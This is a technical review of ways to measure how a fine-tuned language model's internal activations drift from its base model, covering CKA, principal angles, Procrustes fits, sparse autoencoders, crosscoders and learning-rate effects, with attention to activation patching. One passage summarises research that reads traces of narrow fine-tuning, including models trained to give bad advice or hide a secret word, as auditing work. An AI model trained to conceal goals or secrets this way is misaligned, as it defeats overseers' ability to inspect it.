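A stream with thousands of coordinates may do most of its varying within a much smaller subspace. Principal angles compare these subspaces. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, who found CKA too noisy to follow during fine-tuning, use their average. They centre each model's activations, find the $k$ perpendicular directions along which these vary most, and store the directions as the rows of $Q_{\text{base}}$ and $Q_{\text{ft}}$. The mean principal angle is

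$$\mathrm{MPA} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\arccos\!\big(\sigma_i(Q_{\text{base}}Q_{\text{ft}}^{\top})\big),$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th singular value. It is 0 if the subspaces coincide and 90 degrees if they are perpendicular. In the example, with $k = 1$, both models vary only along the second axis, so the angle is 0.

The formula does not depend on which $x_i$ and $y_i$ belong to the same token, so shuffling the rows of $Y$ would not change the angles. A fine-tuned model could therefore swap its vectors for true and false statements, or rotate them within the subspace, and the angles would stay the same.

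The choice of $k$ also affects the angles. When two directions have almost the same variance, a small change can rotate them a long way, as with Jin and colleagues' singular vectors. If the cut-off at $k$ falls between two such directions, the angle can be large even though little has changed. If $k$ is more than half of $d$, at least $2k - d$ of the angles are zero for any two models.

The Procrustes error is what remains after the best possible rotation or reflection:

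$$e = \min_{R^{\top}R = I}\frac{\|X_cR - Y_c\|_F}{\|Y_c\|_F}.$$

The map that minimizes the error is $R = UV^{\top}$, where $X_c^{\top}Y_c = U\Sigma V^{\top}$ is the singular value decomposition. In the example, reversing the sign of the second coordinate turns one model's vectors into the other's, so the error is 0.

An error of 0 means only that some rotation or reflection maps $X_c$ onto $Y_c$. Comparing it with the error without a map, $\|X_c - Y_c\|_F/\|Y_c\|_F$, shows how much of the difference the map explains. Here the error without a map is 200%, and a single reflection accounts for the whole difference. If fitting a map had barely reduced the error, a coordinate change would have been a poor explanation.

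Some studies report a similarity instead of an error. *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* (2026) uses

$$P = \frac{\|X_c^{\top}Y_c\|_*}{\|X_c\|_F\,\|Y_c\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values. This version allows a change of overall scale as well as a rotation, and the error left after fitting both is $\sqrt{1 - P^2}$. A similarity of 0.95 thus leaves an error of 31%.

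| Measure | Rotation of all vectors | Uniform scaling | Constant shift | Two-token example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | registers | ignores | registers | 0.98 |
| Centred cosine (own means) | registers | ignores | ignores | −1 |
| Relative drift | registers | registers | registers | 20% |
| Linear CKA | ignores | ignores | ignores | 1 |
| Mean principal angle | registers only if the subspace moves | ignores | ignores | 0° |
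| Procrustes error | ignores | registers, unless the fit includes a scale | ignores | 0 |

A rotation or a constant shift between the two streams matters for patching, because the patched vector carries it into the other model. Patching can still work with some scaling, because RMS normalisation gives the next layer almost the same input even when the vector is twice its usual length. But that layer then adds an output of ordinary size to a stream that is twice as long, which halves its relative contribution.

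### A few directions or tokens can decide the score

Suppose one coordinate of the stream has a variance of 100 and a hundred others have a variance of 1 each. The large coordinate is identical in the two models, and the other hundred are completely unrelated. With plenty of tokens,

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{100^2}{100^2 + 100 \times 1^2} \approx 0.99.$$

Half of the total variance is unrelated, and a layer that reads any of the hundred small coordinates would receive noise from a patch. The Procrustes similarity is 0.5, which is closer to the truth because CKA squares the singular values of $X_c^{\top}Y_c$, while Procrustes sums them without squaring. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves more generally that CKA depends on the square of a component's variance, while a close relative of the Procrustes score depends on the variance itself.

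*Geometric Stability* (2026) shows how much a single component can affect CKA. Removing the largest component from a set of synthetic activations lowered their CKA with the original set from 1 to 0.27. By the same arithmetic, keeping only that component would leave CKA at about 0.96.

Small components of a representation can matter a great deal to whatever reads it. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) took ten copies of the language model BERT, deleted between 0 and 767 of the smallest of their 768 components, and trained probes to tell positive sentences from negative ones using what was left. A good dissimilarity measure should generally give higher scores to the damaged representations whose probes lost more accuracy. The rank correlation between dissimilarity and lost accuracy was 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.75 for CKA.

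This problem is extreme in current language models, because a few of their coordinates take values far above the rest. *LastOPD* (Yang, Fang et al., 2026) found these "massive activations" in all five models it surveyed. The middle layers of Qwen3-1.7B-Base and the larger Qwen3-4B had a CKA of 0.99, although the first model scored 24.5% on a set of mathematics problems and the second scored 82.9%. After the two models' vectors were projected to a common width, their cosine similarity was 0.88 with the massive coordinates and 0.29 without them.

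One remedy is to leave such coordinates out, as *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) does with the five of highest variance. The score then better reflects the rest of the stream, but a patch copies the large coordinates too, and later layers may depend on them. Reporting the score both with and without them seems safest.

A single token can have the same effect. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, during debugging, the average vectors for any two words, even random ones, had a cosine of about 1.000. One token near the start of the text had such a large activation that it determined the average, so the study excluded the first position from then on. Such a token would also distort CKA. For example, if two models share one token vector of length 1,000, and their other 999 token vectors have length 10, are spread over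 a hundred directions and are unrelated between the models, CKA is about 0.9999.

An outlier that appears in only one model pushes CKA the other way. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, split a centred set of activations into two groups and moved one group by a distance $c$ in some direction. As $c$ grows, the CKA between the original and altered sets approaches

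$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\bar{x}_S\|^2}{\overline{\|x\|^2}}\cdot\sqrt{D}, \qquad D = \frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

Here $S$ is the smaller group, $\rho$ is its share of the tokens and $\bar{x}_S$ is its original mean. The middle fraction is the squared length of that mean divided by the average squared length of all the vectors. The $\lambda_j$ are the variances along the principal components, and $D$, the effective dimension, is roughly the number of directions that carry most of the variance. If the smaller group is one token, with a vector of typical length, among 10,000, and $D$ is 100, the limit is 0.001, even though the other 9,999 tokens haven't moved relative to one another.

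Davari and colleagues also moved the activations of one class in an image classifier in a direction that kept the classes separable. CKA between the original and moved activations fell towards 0, although a single linear classifier still labelled more than 90% of both sets correctly. In another experiment, they trained networks to have almost any pattern of CKA between layers, with little loss of accuracy. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that training language models to lower CKA produced low scores between models whose outputs remained very similar.

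These changes were deliberate, and Davari and colleagues accept that many applications won't encounter them. Still, the manipulations count against the claim in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* that a low CKA is "definitive evidence" of a fundamental change in how a model arranges its inputs, because displacing a handful of tokens would be enough to produce a low CKA.

### Too few tokens

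CKA is also too high when there are few tokens relative to the width of the stream. The cause is the diagonal of each inner-product table, which contains each token's inner product with itself. These entries are always positive, so the tables of two unrelated models resemble each other along the diagonal. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that the diagonal's contribution shrinks only in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens.

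Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for random matrices. If both have $d$ columns, it simplifies to

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{d}{d + n + 1}.$$

If the residual streams have 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated models would score 0.98 on 100 tokens, 0.80 on 1,000 tokens, and still 0.09 on 40,960 tokens. These figures assume that activations vary equally in all directions, which is not true of real models.

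The standard correction removes the diagonal. *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* writes it compactly as

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{corr}} = \frac{H_{XY}}{\sqrt{H_{XX}H_{YY}}}, \qquad H_{XY} = S_{XY} - \frac{n}{n-2}R_{XY} + \frac{T_XT_Y}{(n-1)(n-2)}.$$

With both matrices centred, $S_{XY}$ is $\|X_c^{\top}Y_c\|_F^2$, the numerator of ordinary CKA. $R_{XY}$ is the part of $S_{XY}$ that comes from the diagonal, which is the sum over tokens of the token's squared length in one model times its squared length in the other. $T_X$ and $T_Y$ are each model's total squared length over all tokens. The corrected score is close to 0 for unrelated activations and can be negative.

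The correction does not make CKA sensitive to rotation. If the two-token example had a thousand copies of each token, the corrected CKA would still be exactly 1, because reversing the sign of a coordinate changes none of the terms in the formula.

Correcting for chance also does little about massive activations. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) describes the chance level as growing with $d/n$, but *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that it depends on the effective dimension $D$ rather than the width itself. In the earlier example with one large coordinate and a hundred small ones, $D$ is only about 4. The chance level with a thousand tokens is therefore below 1%, so the correction barely changes the misleading 0.99.

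Gröger and colleagues propose a more general remedy. They shuffle the rows of $Y$, which pairs each base activation with the wrong token, and recompute the score many times. They take a high percentile of the shuffled scores, $\tau$, as the new zero. The calibrated score is $(s - \tau)/(1 - \tau)$, or 0 if $s$ is below $\tau$. This works for CKA, cosine and Procrustes, but not for principal angles, which don't change when the rows are shuffled. However, a model and its fine-tuned version can very easily score above chance.

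Searching for the best match among many pairs of layers inflates the result further, since the highest of a thousand chance scores will be well above the average. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by calibrating the maximum against chance, after which the tendency of larger models to have higher CKA across vision and language largely disappeared. Shi and colleagues reply that the calibration may have caused this, because the chance level of a maximum also rises with effective dimension. For the LLaMA-1 models, the calibration turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85. Someone comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version can avoid this dispute, because layer 10 of one corresponds to layer 10 of the other, so no search is needed.

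Chun and colleagues found that even the corrected CKA errs in the opposite direction, giving too low a score, when a researcher records only a sample of each network's neurons. Two perfectly aligned networks with an effective dimension of 100 would score about 0.5 if the researcher sampled 100 neurons separately from each. This is a serious problem for brain recordings but rarely for language models, where every coordinate is available.

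A small sample can also make the Procrustes fit look better than it is. In a very wide stream, a few random vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another, so a rotation can carry almost any small set onto any other. Truong and Phan (2026), in *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, point out that the fit gives no information about directions that the sample doesn't span. For image classifiers with 512 coordinates, they treated fits on 100 or 500 examples as stress tests and relied mainly on fits on 1,000 or 5,000. They also measured the error on examples not used for fitting, as anyone comparing language models should.

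### Matching the measure to the question

Relative drift, the size of the change divided by the size of the centred base activations, is the natural first measure for patching because it registers every kind of change. Centred cosine shows how much of the change is in direction. If drift is large but CKA is high, a rotation may be responsible. Comparing the error on new text before and after a Procrustes fit tests that explanation. Principal angles show whether the main directions of variation have moved. Scores for individual layers, with and without the first token and the largest coordinates, are more informative than one average.

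Even a full set of good scores would not justify a patch, because these measures weight directions by how much the activations vary along them, while later layers weight them by how strongly they read them. Wu gives an exact formula for the last step of the model, where a fixed matrix turns the final state into word scores. Let $u_a$ and $u_b$ be the rows of that matrix for two possible next words, and let $m$ be the first word's lead over the second. If the final state moves by $\delta$, the new lead is

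$$m' = m + (u_a - u_b)\cdot\delta.$$

A small movement along $u_a - u_b$ can reverse the choice between these two words, while a movement perpendicular to it has no effect, however large. In the two-token example, the actual drift of 20% reverses a direct readout of the second coordinate, whereas changing the first coordinate from 10 to 15, a drift of about 50%, would leave that readout unchanged. No such simple formula exists for a patch in a middle layer, because all the layers above process the change before it reaches the output.

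The cosine similarity between two models' states can rise while one model's performance falls. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to imitate the internal states of the 4-billion-parameter one at every layer. After the first few steps, the cosine between the models' projected states kept rising, from 0.97 to 0.98, while the smaller model's score on the mathematics problems fell by about 35 points. These models differ in size, so the case is more extreme than ordinary fine-tuning, but it is a good reason to check what a model does with an activation as well as how similar the activation is to the other model's.

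The two-token example needs the same kind of check. The fine-tuned model's answers to the two statements would show whether the sign convention has reversed or the model has learned to give wrong answers. No calculation on the four vectors can distinguish these two cases.

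## Where do the two residual streams differ?

Drift between a base model and its fine-tuned version tends to grow with depth, is larger at some tokens than at others, and affects a few features much more than the rest.

### Four fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 1B

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, each on one task. Gemma 3 1B is a small Google model with 26 layers and a residual stream of 1,152 dimensions. Three of the copies had 2,000 training examples, and the fourth, which learned to write function calls, had 50. Google had already instruction-tuned the starting model, so the comparison covers a light second round of fine-tuning. Turning a pretrained model into an assistant may well change more.

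Chopra ran the original model and each copy on new examples of that copy's task and averaged the cosine similarity between their activations over all tokens. Chopra also passed both sets of activations through a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 262,144 features, which Google had trained on the original model, and took the cosine similarity between the resulting feature activations. Each cell below gives the raw cosine, then the SAE cosine, at the end of training.

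| Task | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.996 / 0.874 | 0.992 / 0.830 | 0.960 / 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 / 0.894 | 0.993 / 0.909 | 0.968 / 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 / 0.898 | 0.996 / 0.883 | 0.980 / 0.707 |
| Function calls | 0.999 / 0.949 | 0.995 / 0.957 | 0.976 / 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that fine-tuning leaves the raw geometry largely undisturbed while the underlying features diverge. This slightly understates the change in geometry. If the vectors keep their length, a cosine of 0.996 means they have moved by 9% of that length, but a cosine of 0.960 means 28%.

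Part of the gap between the two cosines probably comes from the large average vector that activations share. The SAE computes its features as

$$z = \mathrm{JumpReLU}_{\tau}\big((h - b_{\text{dec}})W_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}\big),$$

where $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a fixed vector, usually close to the average activation, and $\tau$ is a list of thresholds, one per feature. Subtracting $b_{\text{dec}}$ removes most of the shared average, which the raw cosine keeps. Suppose that this average makes up 91% of the squared length of a layer-22 vector in both models, and that the remaining parts have a cosine of only 0.557. The raw cosine is then about $0.91 + 0.09 \times 0.557 = 0.96$. These are the two figures for the sentence task, so there is no contradiction between them. Chopra doesn't report how large the average is, so it may explain less of the gap than this.

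The SAE can also magnify a small change. JumpReLU sets a feature to zero whenever its value is below the threshold. With a threshold of 5, if a feature's value falls from 5.1 to 4.9, its output falls from 5.1 to 0. If a token activates ten features equally and a small change switches three of them off and three others on, the cosine between the two lists of feature values falls to 0.7.

A dictionary of this size makes such switches more likely, because it has about 228 features for every dimension of the stream and many of them must point in similar directions. When a near-duplicate replaces a feature, the stream hardly changes, but the SAE cosine falls as if the two features were unrelated.

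Because the SAE was frozen, any change in its output must reflect a change in the model, as Chopra argues, but this doesn't show how large that change is. The pattern also held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 features, which makes near-duplicate features a less likely explanation, though the thresholds could still explain it. The missing control is to add random noise of the same length as the drift to the original activations and pass the result through the SAE. If noise also lowered the cosine to about 0.56, the SAE result would add little to the comparison of raw activations. If the cosine stayed near 0.9, fine-tuning would have moved the activations along directions that strongly affect the features.

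After subtracting the average drift, Chopra found that a single direction accounted for 68 to 89% of the remaining variance at layer 7, depending on the task, but only 17 to 33% at layer 22. The drift at layer 7 therefore looks much simpler. However, the analysis included every token position, and a few tokens with extreme activations, which SAEs also handle badly, could produce a dominant direction by themselves.

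The claims about which features changed are weaker because they rest on few features. Chopra shifted the original activations along the most disruptive drift directions and had a language model classify the ten features that most often switched on or off for each direction. At layer 22 for the sentence task, 40% of the features were related to computer code, which is only four out of ten.

By both cosines, the safety-trained copy changed more at layer 22 than at layer 7, as the other copies did. Chopra also concludes that safety training acts unusually early, because 30 features "flipped" at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. Those totals follow from the method, which selected three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22 and took ten features from each direction.

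### Later layers change more

Studies of larger models find the same trend with depth. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared published base and fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of four OLMo 2 models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The fine-tuned versions had gone through supervised training only. In the 32-billion-parameter model, linear CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. The distance between the two models' average activations was below 1 for most of the depth and rose above 12 in the last five layers. This distance is harder to interpret than CKA because it isn't adjusted for the size of the activations, which grows sharply near the last layer.

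Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on six datasets covering sentiment, question answering and translation (*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*). For all of them, CKA fell most in roughly the last tenth of the layers, to about 0.7 to 0.9.

The profile seems to be stable for a given model and task. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) measured CKA on 150 prompts and found the largest divergence at the third layer from the end. Paraphrasing the prompts gave almost the same profile (a correlation of 0.99), and so did repeating the fine-tuning with other random seeds.

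CKA ignores rotation, so a rotated basis alone cannot explain the drop in the last layers. A change in content is more likely, since the model's next-word prediction forms in these layers. Zhao, Gong and colleagues tried to predict the next token directly from each layer of the largest OLMo 2 model. Accuracy was below 5% for the first 50 layers and then rose above 60% on exam questions. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to produce different words, so we should expect the streams to differ most in the layers that determine those words.

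The residual stream is a running total, so a difference that enters at layer 5 can still be there at layer 50. Drift can therefore be large at a late layer even if other layers' weights changed more. If every layer contributed an independent change of the same size, the total difference would grow with the square root of the number of layers.

The weights also seem to play a part. When Zhao, Gong and colleagues fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, its attention weights changed about twice as much in the last layer as in the early ones.

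### The layers that change most may not matter most

The results of Li and colleagues count against patching only the layers with the largest drift to save time. Li and colleagues used edge attribution patching, which estimates how much the output would change if one connection between two components carried its activation from a corrupted input. The estimate multiplies the change in activation by the gradient of the output score, so it doesn't require a separate run for every connection.

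Li and colleagues kept the 400 highest-scoring connections for each task and tested them by actually patching them. Corrupting those connections lowered performance by 79 to 86%, compared with 44 to 67% for 400 random ones. The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, often not the ones whose attention patterns had changed most.

This finding rests mainly on comparing layer-by-layer plots of attention change and importance. It is only indirect evidence about drift in the residual stream, because attention patterns describe which tokens a head attends to, and they can change without much effect on the stream or stay the same while the stream changes. A component's importance to a task also doesn't show that fine-tuning altered it, since a component can be essential in both checkpoints and hardly differ between them.

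A training experiment also suggests that training only the last layers, which change most in ordinary fine-tuning, is a poor way to teach arithmetic. Zhao, Gong and colleagues divided OLMo 2 7B into five blocks of layers and added LoRA corrections to different blocks, keeping the number of trainable weights roughly the same. Training only the second block gave 37.5% accuracy on school mathematics, compared with 28% when they spread the corrections over all layers. In the 1-billion-parameter model, training only the last block gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for all layers.

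### One dictionary for both models

CKA and cosine give the amount of change at a layer without identifying what changed. A crosscoder can do this. It is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for two models at once, with two directions for each feature. From a pair of activations for the same token, it computes a single strength $f_j$ for feature $j$ and rebuilds both vectors:

$$\hat h_{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b_{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h_{\text{ft}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{ft}} + b_{\text{ft}}.$$

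If a feature helps rebuild both activations, both its directions should have substantial length. If it exists only in the fine-tuned model, $d_j^{\text{base}}$ should shrink to nearly zero.

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained two crosscoders with 73,728 features each on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using web pages and conversations. The crosscoders differed only in how they kept the number of active features small, but they gave very different counts.

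| Feature type | L1 penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat model only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Base model only | 1,437 | 5 |

The remaining features fell between these categories or were hardly ever active. The share of the dictionary specific to the chat model is 4.3% in the first column and 0.2% in the second.

Most of the difference comes from the L1 penalty, which is $f_j(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{ft}}\|)$ for each feature. When a feature is present in both models but weaker in the base model, removing its base direction can reduce the penalty by more than the small increase in reconstruction error. The crosscoder then sets that direction to zero, and the feature looks new in the fine-tuned model. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

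The penalty is also the same for one shared feature as for two separate ones. Suppose a concept has a direction of length 1 in each model and a strength of 1. The penalty for a shared feature is $1 \times (1 + 1) = 2$. The total penalty for a chat-only feature and a base-only feature is $1 \times (0 + 1) + 1 \times (1 + 0) = 2$, and the pair rebuilds the activations equally well. BatchTopK instead fixes the average number of active features per token, here at 100. Two separate features count twice toward that number and a shared feature counts once, which favors the shared feature.

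To test for these errors, Minder and colleagues measured how well each supposedly chat-only feature could explain the base model's activations. Most of those from the L1 crosscoder explained too much of these activations to count as specific to the chat model, but most of the 134 from BatchTopK did not.

BatchTopK may undercount the features specific to one model, because it selects features by their total benefit to both. It would choose a shared feature that benefits each model by 0.6 over a specific feature that benefits one model by 1.0. When Minder and colleagues selected features separately for each model, they found more chat-only features, but too many were again false positives. The figure of 134 is therefore better evidence that few features are specific to the chat model than of their exact number.

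*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) addresses the bias by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. This makes features specific to one model easier to find, but the researcher sets their maximum number in advance, so the number found no longer measures how many exist.

The directions of the shared features are better evidence about whether the models share a basis than the feature counts are. A crosscoder can give a feature unrelated directions in the two models. In the L1 version, 90% of the shared features had a cosine above 0.9 between their two directions, and in the BatchTopK version 61% did. Two random directions in this stream would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in size, so even 61% is far more than a scrambled basis would give. Both directions of a feature started training from the same values, which somewhat favours agreement. It's unclear whether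 the other 39% of shared features in the BatchTopK version moved during fine-tuning or the crosscoder estimated them less precisely.

Among the L1 crosscoder's errors, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a chat-only feature and a base-only feature had directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were mainly active in different contexts. The two models appear to represent such a concept along the same direction but use it at different times, so their activations differ in content even though they share coordinates.

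### Features and tokens specific to chat

The chat-only features from BatchTopK are mostly easy to interpret. Some respond to harmful requests, others to false statements by the user, requests for a summary, or questions about the model's own feelings. Minder and colleagues could not tell whether these features are new or whether the chat model uses existing ones in new situations.

Forty percent of the chat-only features were active mainly on template tokens, the markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. This makes sense, since the base model had little reason to learn what these markers mean.

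In a patching experiment, Minder and colleagues replaced the chat model's middle-layer activations with the base model's, then ran the chat model's upper layers on them. They measured how much this changed the chat model's next-token predictions using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The average KL divergence was more than three times as large near the start of a reply as over the whole reply.

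Adding the full difference captured by the crosscoder back to the base activations removed 78% of the early damage and 59% of the overall damage. At the start of the reply, restoring the chat model's activations at the template tokens alone reduced the damage at least as much as adding back the more chat-specific half of the top-ranked features, which removed about 50% of it. A patch at a template token can therefore have a much larger effect than one in the middle of a user's question, and averaging over all tokens would hide this difference.

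### Narrow fine-tuning leaves a constant offset

Chat training covers many subjects. Researchers also train models on one narrow subject, often to study how an unwanted behaviour arises, and this produces a different form of drift.

Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss it. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, explain that the changes are small and rare, so features common to both models take up nearly all the available places. They added a term to the training loss that forces the non-shared features to account for the difference between the two activations:

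$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\|(h_{\text{ft}} - h_{\text{base}}) - \sum_{j \in \text{non-shared}} f_j\,(d_j^{\text{ft}} - d_j^{\text{base}})\Big\|^2.$$

In ten narrowly trained models, this produced features that Kassem and colleagues could add or subtract to strengthen or weaken the trained behaviour. For example, one feature in a model trained on false reports about an abortion vote in Kansas responded to words about abortion and voting margins.

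A much simpler method also works. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 narrowly trained models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, some had learned to give bad advice, and some had learned to hide a secret word. One had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. The method is to run the base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and average the difference at each of the first five positions,

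$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h_{\text{ft},j}(x_i) - h_{\text{base},j}(x_i)\big),$$

using the middle layer. Averaging over unrelated texts cancels most of what depends on the text and leaves an offset that is present whatever the input.

These offsets revealed the subject of the training. One test placed the offset in a prompt that makes a model repeat a word, and recorded which words became likely. For a Gemma model trained on false facts about baking, the most likely word was "Culinary", with a probability of 52%. Another test added the offset at every position while the fine-tuned model wrote an answer. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model with a preference for cats included a "cozy cat coffee" in its answer. A language-model agent with access to such results identified the broad aim of the training more than twice as well as agents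 that could only question the models.

The offset looks like a form of overfitting. The training examples all share a subject, so the model can lower its loss by keeping that subject active on all text. Removing the offset made the fine-tuned models worse on their training data and better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training data mostly prevented the offset, but sometimes made the model learn the intended material less well. Such offsets may therefore be much weaker after broad training such as chat-tuning.

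For patching, an offset of this kind means that

$$h_{\text{ft}}(x) = h_{\text{base}}(x) + b + \delta(x),$$

where $b$ is the same for every input. Copying $h_{\text{ft}}(x)$ into the base model imports $b$ along with $\delta(x)$. If the base model then starts to mention cakes, a researcher might conclude that the patched token carried information about baking, when any token from the fine-tuned model could have had the same effect. Copying in the other direction removes $b$ from the patched positions, which may weaken the trained behaviour there for reasons unrelated to the prompt.

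Neither CKA nor cosine similarity centred on each model's own mean detects the average offset $b$, and subtracting $b$ would discard part of what the fine-tuned model learned. A better control is to add $b$ alone to the base model's activations and compare the result with the full patch. Any additional effect of the full patch then comes from differences that vary with the input. Estimating $b$ at the positions being patched is safer than using the published averages, which cover only the first five tokens and differ between positions.

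## How do learning rate and length of training affect compatibility?

Under Adam, a run with ten times the learning rate can move the weights up to ten times as far in the same number of steps. But it also tends to learn faster, so a developer may stop it sooner. Comparing learning rates fairly therefore means measuring how far the activations have moved once the models have learned the same amount.

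### Comparing runs at equal training loss

Rofin and colleagues made this comparison using their mean principal angle, the average angle between the main subspaces of the two residual streams. They fine-tuned four base models with about a billion parameters each (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) on replies that human raters preferred in Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations. Each run used AdamW, a variant of Adam, with batches of 256 examples. The learning rate rose over the first 20 steps and then stayed constant, so that a decay schedule would not obscure differences between runs. Training stopped after three consecutive checks, 500 steps apart, showed no improvement on held-out conversations, or at step 30,000.

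They then plotted the angle against training loss instead of the number of steps. At any given loss, the models trained with higher learning rates had larger angles to their base models. These models also lost more accuracy on six general tests of science knowledge and common sense, which none of the training data covered, though every run lost some. Training on a second dataset, Tülu 3, gave the same ordering of angles, but most of the drop in accuracy came early, and accuracy then stayed roughly level.

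The simplest explanation of the gap may be that the runs with high learning rates moved their weights further. Rofin and colleagues argue that the size of the weight change can't trivially explain the gap, since all the models reached the same loss. This doesn't follow, because two models can reach the same loss after moving very different distances from their base model. For someone choosing a model to patch, the explanation matters less than the finding that two models can fit the training data equally well and differ considerably in how close they remain to the base model.

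Most of the difference between learning rates appeared early. In OLMo 1, the angle rose quickly over the first steps and then more slowly, and runs with higher learning rates already had larger angles while their losses were still similar. Lowering the learning rate from the start would therefore probably preserve more of the original geometry than cutting a run short.

Different kinds of drift could produce this angle. If fine-tuning adds a strong new feature to the residual stream, the main subspace tilts towards it and the angle grows, even if every old direction keeps its meaning. A partial rotation of the basis would also increase the angle. The lost accuracy on general tests suggests that at least some of the change was in content, since a pure change of coordinates would not change the model's answers.

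### Why larger steps cost more drift

To find the cause, Rofin and colleagues looked inside single updates. For an update from weights $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$, they evaluated the models in between,

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_t + \alpha\,\theta_{t+1}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1,$$

which shows what a smaller step in the same direction would have done. Over the first 100 steps of training, the angle grew roughly in proportion to $\alpha$. The loss was convex on average, meaning that it fell steeply at first and then levelled off. The second half of a step therefore added as much drift as the first half but reduced the loss by less.

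A quadratic loss makes the trade-off explicit. Suppose that a step of size $\eta$ lowers the loss by $\eta - c\eta^2/2$, where $c$ is the curvature of the loss along the step, and adds drift $k\eta$. The drift for each unit of loss removed is then

$$\frac{k\eta}{\eta - c\eta^2/2} = \frac{k}{1 - c\eta/2}.$$

With $c = k = 1$, a step of 0.2 lowers the loss by 0.18 and a step of 1 lowers it by 0.5. Lowering the loss by 9 therefore takes 50 steps of 0.2, for a total drift of 10, or 18 steps of 1, for a total drift of 18.

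This arithmetic assumes that every step starts from an equally favourable position, which becomes less realistic as training goes on. Runs with different learning rates also pass through different weights. The measurements support the explanation better for the early phase, when most of the gap appears, than for the thousands of steps that follow.

Rofin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a much simpler model, a regression whose weights are the products of two trainable lists of numbers. They started it from a solution that used one set of input features and trained it on data that required a different, partly overlapping set. With a small learning rate, the model learned the new features and largely kept the old ones. With a large learning rate, it also fitted the data but lost many of the old features that the new task didn't need.

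### The same learning rate on a different base model

The curvature $c$ and the learning rate $\eta$ enter the formula only as a product, so doubling either has the same effect. At $c\eta = 2$, a step no longer reduces the loss. Sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction, differs between base models and even between checkpoints of one pretraining run.

Sharpness is impractical to compute exactly for a large model, so Rofin and colleagues estimated it by adding small random noise to all the weights and measuring how much the model's next-token predictions changed. On a 14-million-parameter model, where they could also compute the exact value, the estimate rose and fell with it. Across five language models, the estimate increased during pretraining. When they fine-tuned earlier and later pretraining checkpoints with the same learning rate, the later ones drifted more per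 unit of step size and were more likely to overshoot the minimum of the loss, much as if the learning rate had been higher.

The increase in sharpness seems to come from the end of pretraining, when developers usually lower the learning rate. With learning rate $\eta$, gradient descent tends to move into sharper regions until the sharpness reaches about $2/\eta$, where steps become unstable, so lowering the rate raises that limit. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, had a constant learning rate for most of its pretraining. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned its checkpoints for 500 steps each and found that the angle to the base model was nearly the same for all checkpoints from before the pretraining rate began to fall. For later checkpoints, the angle rose steeply at all four layers they examined.

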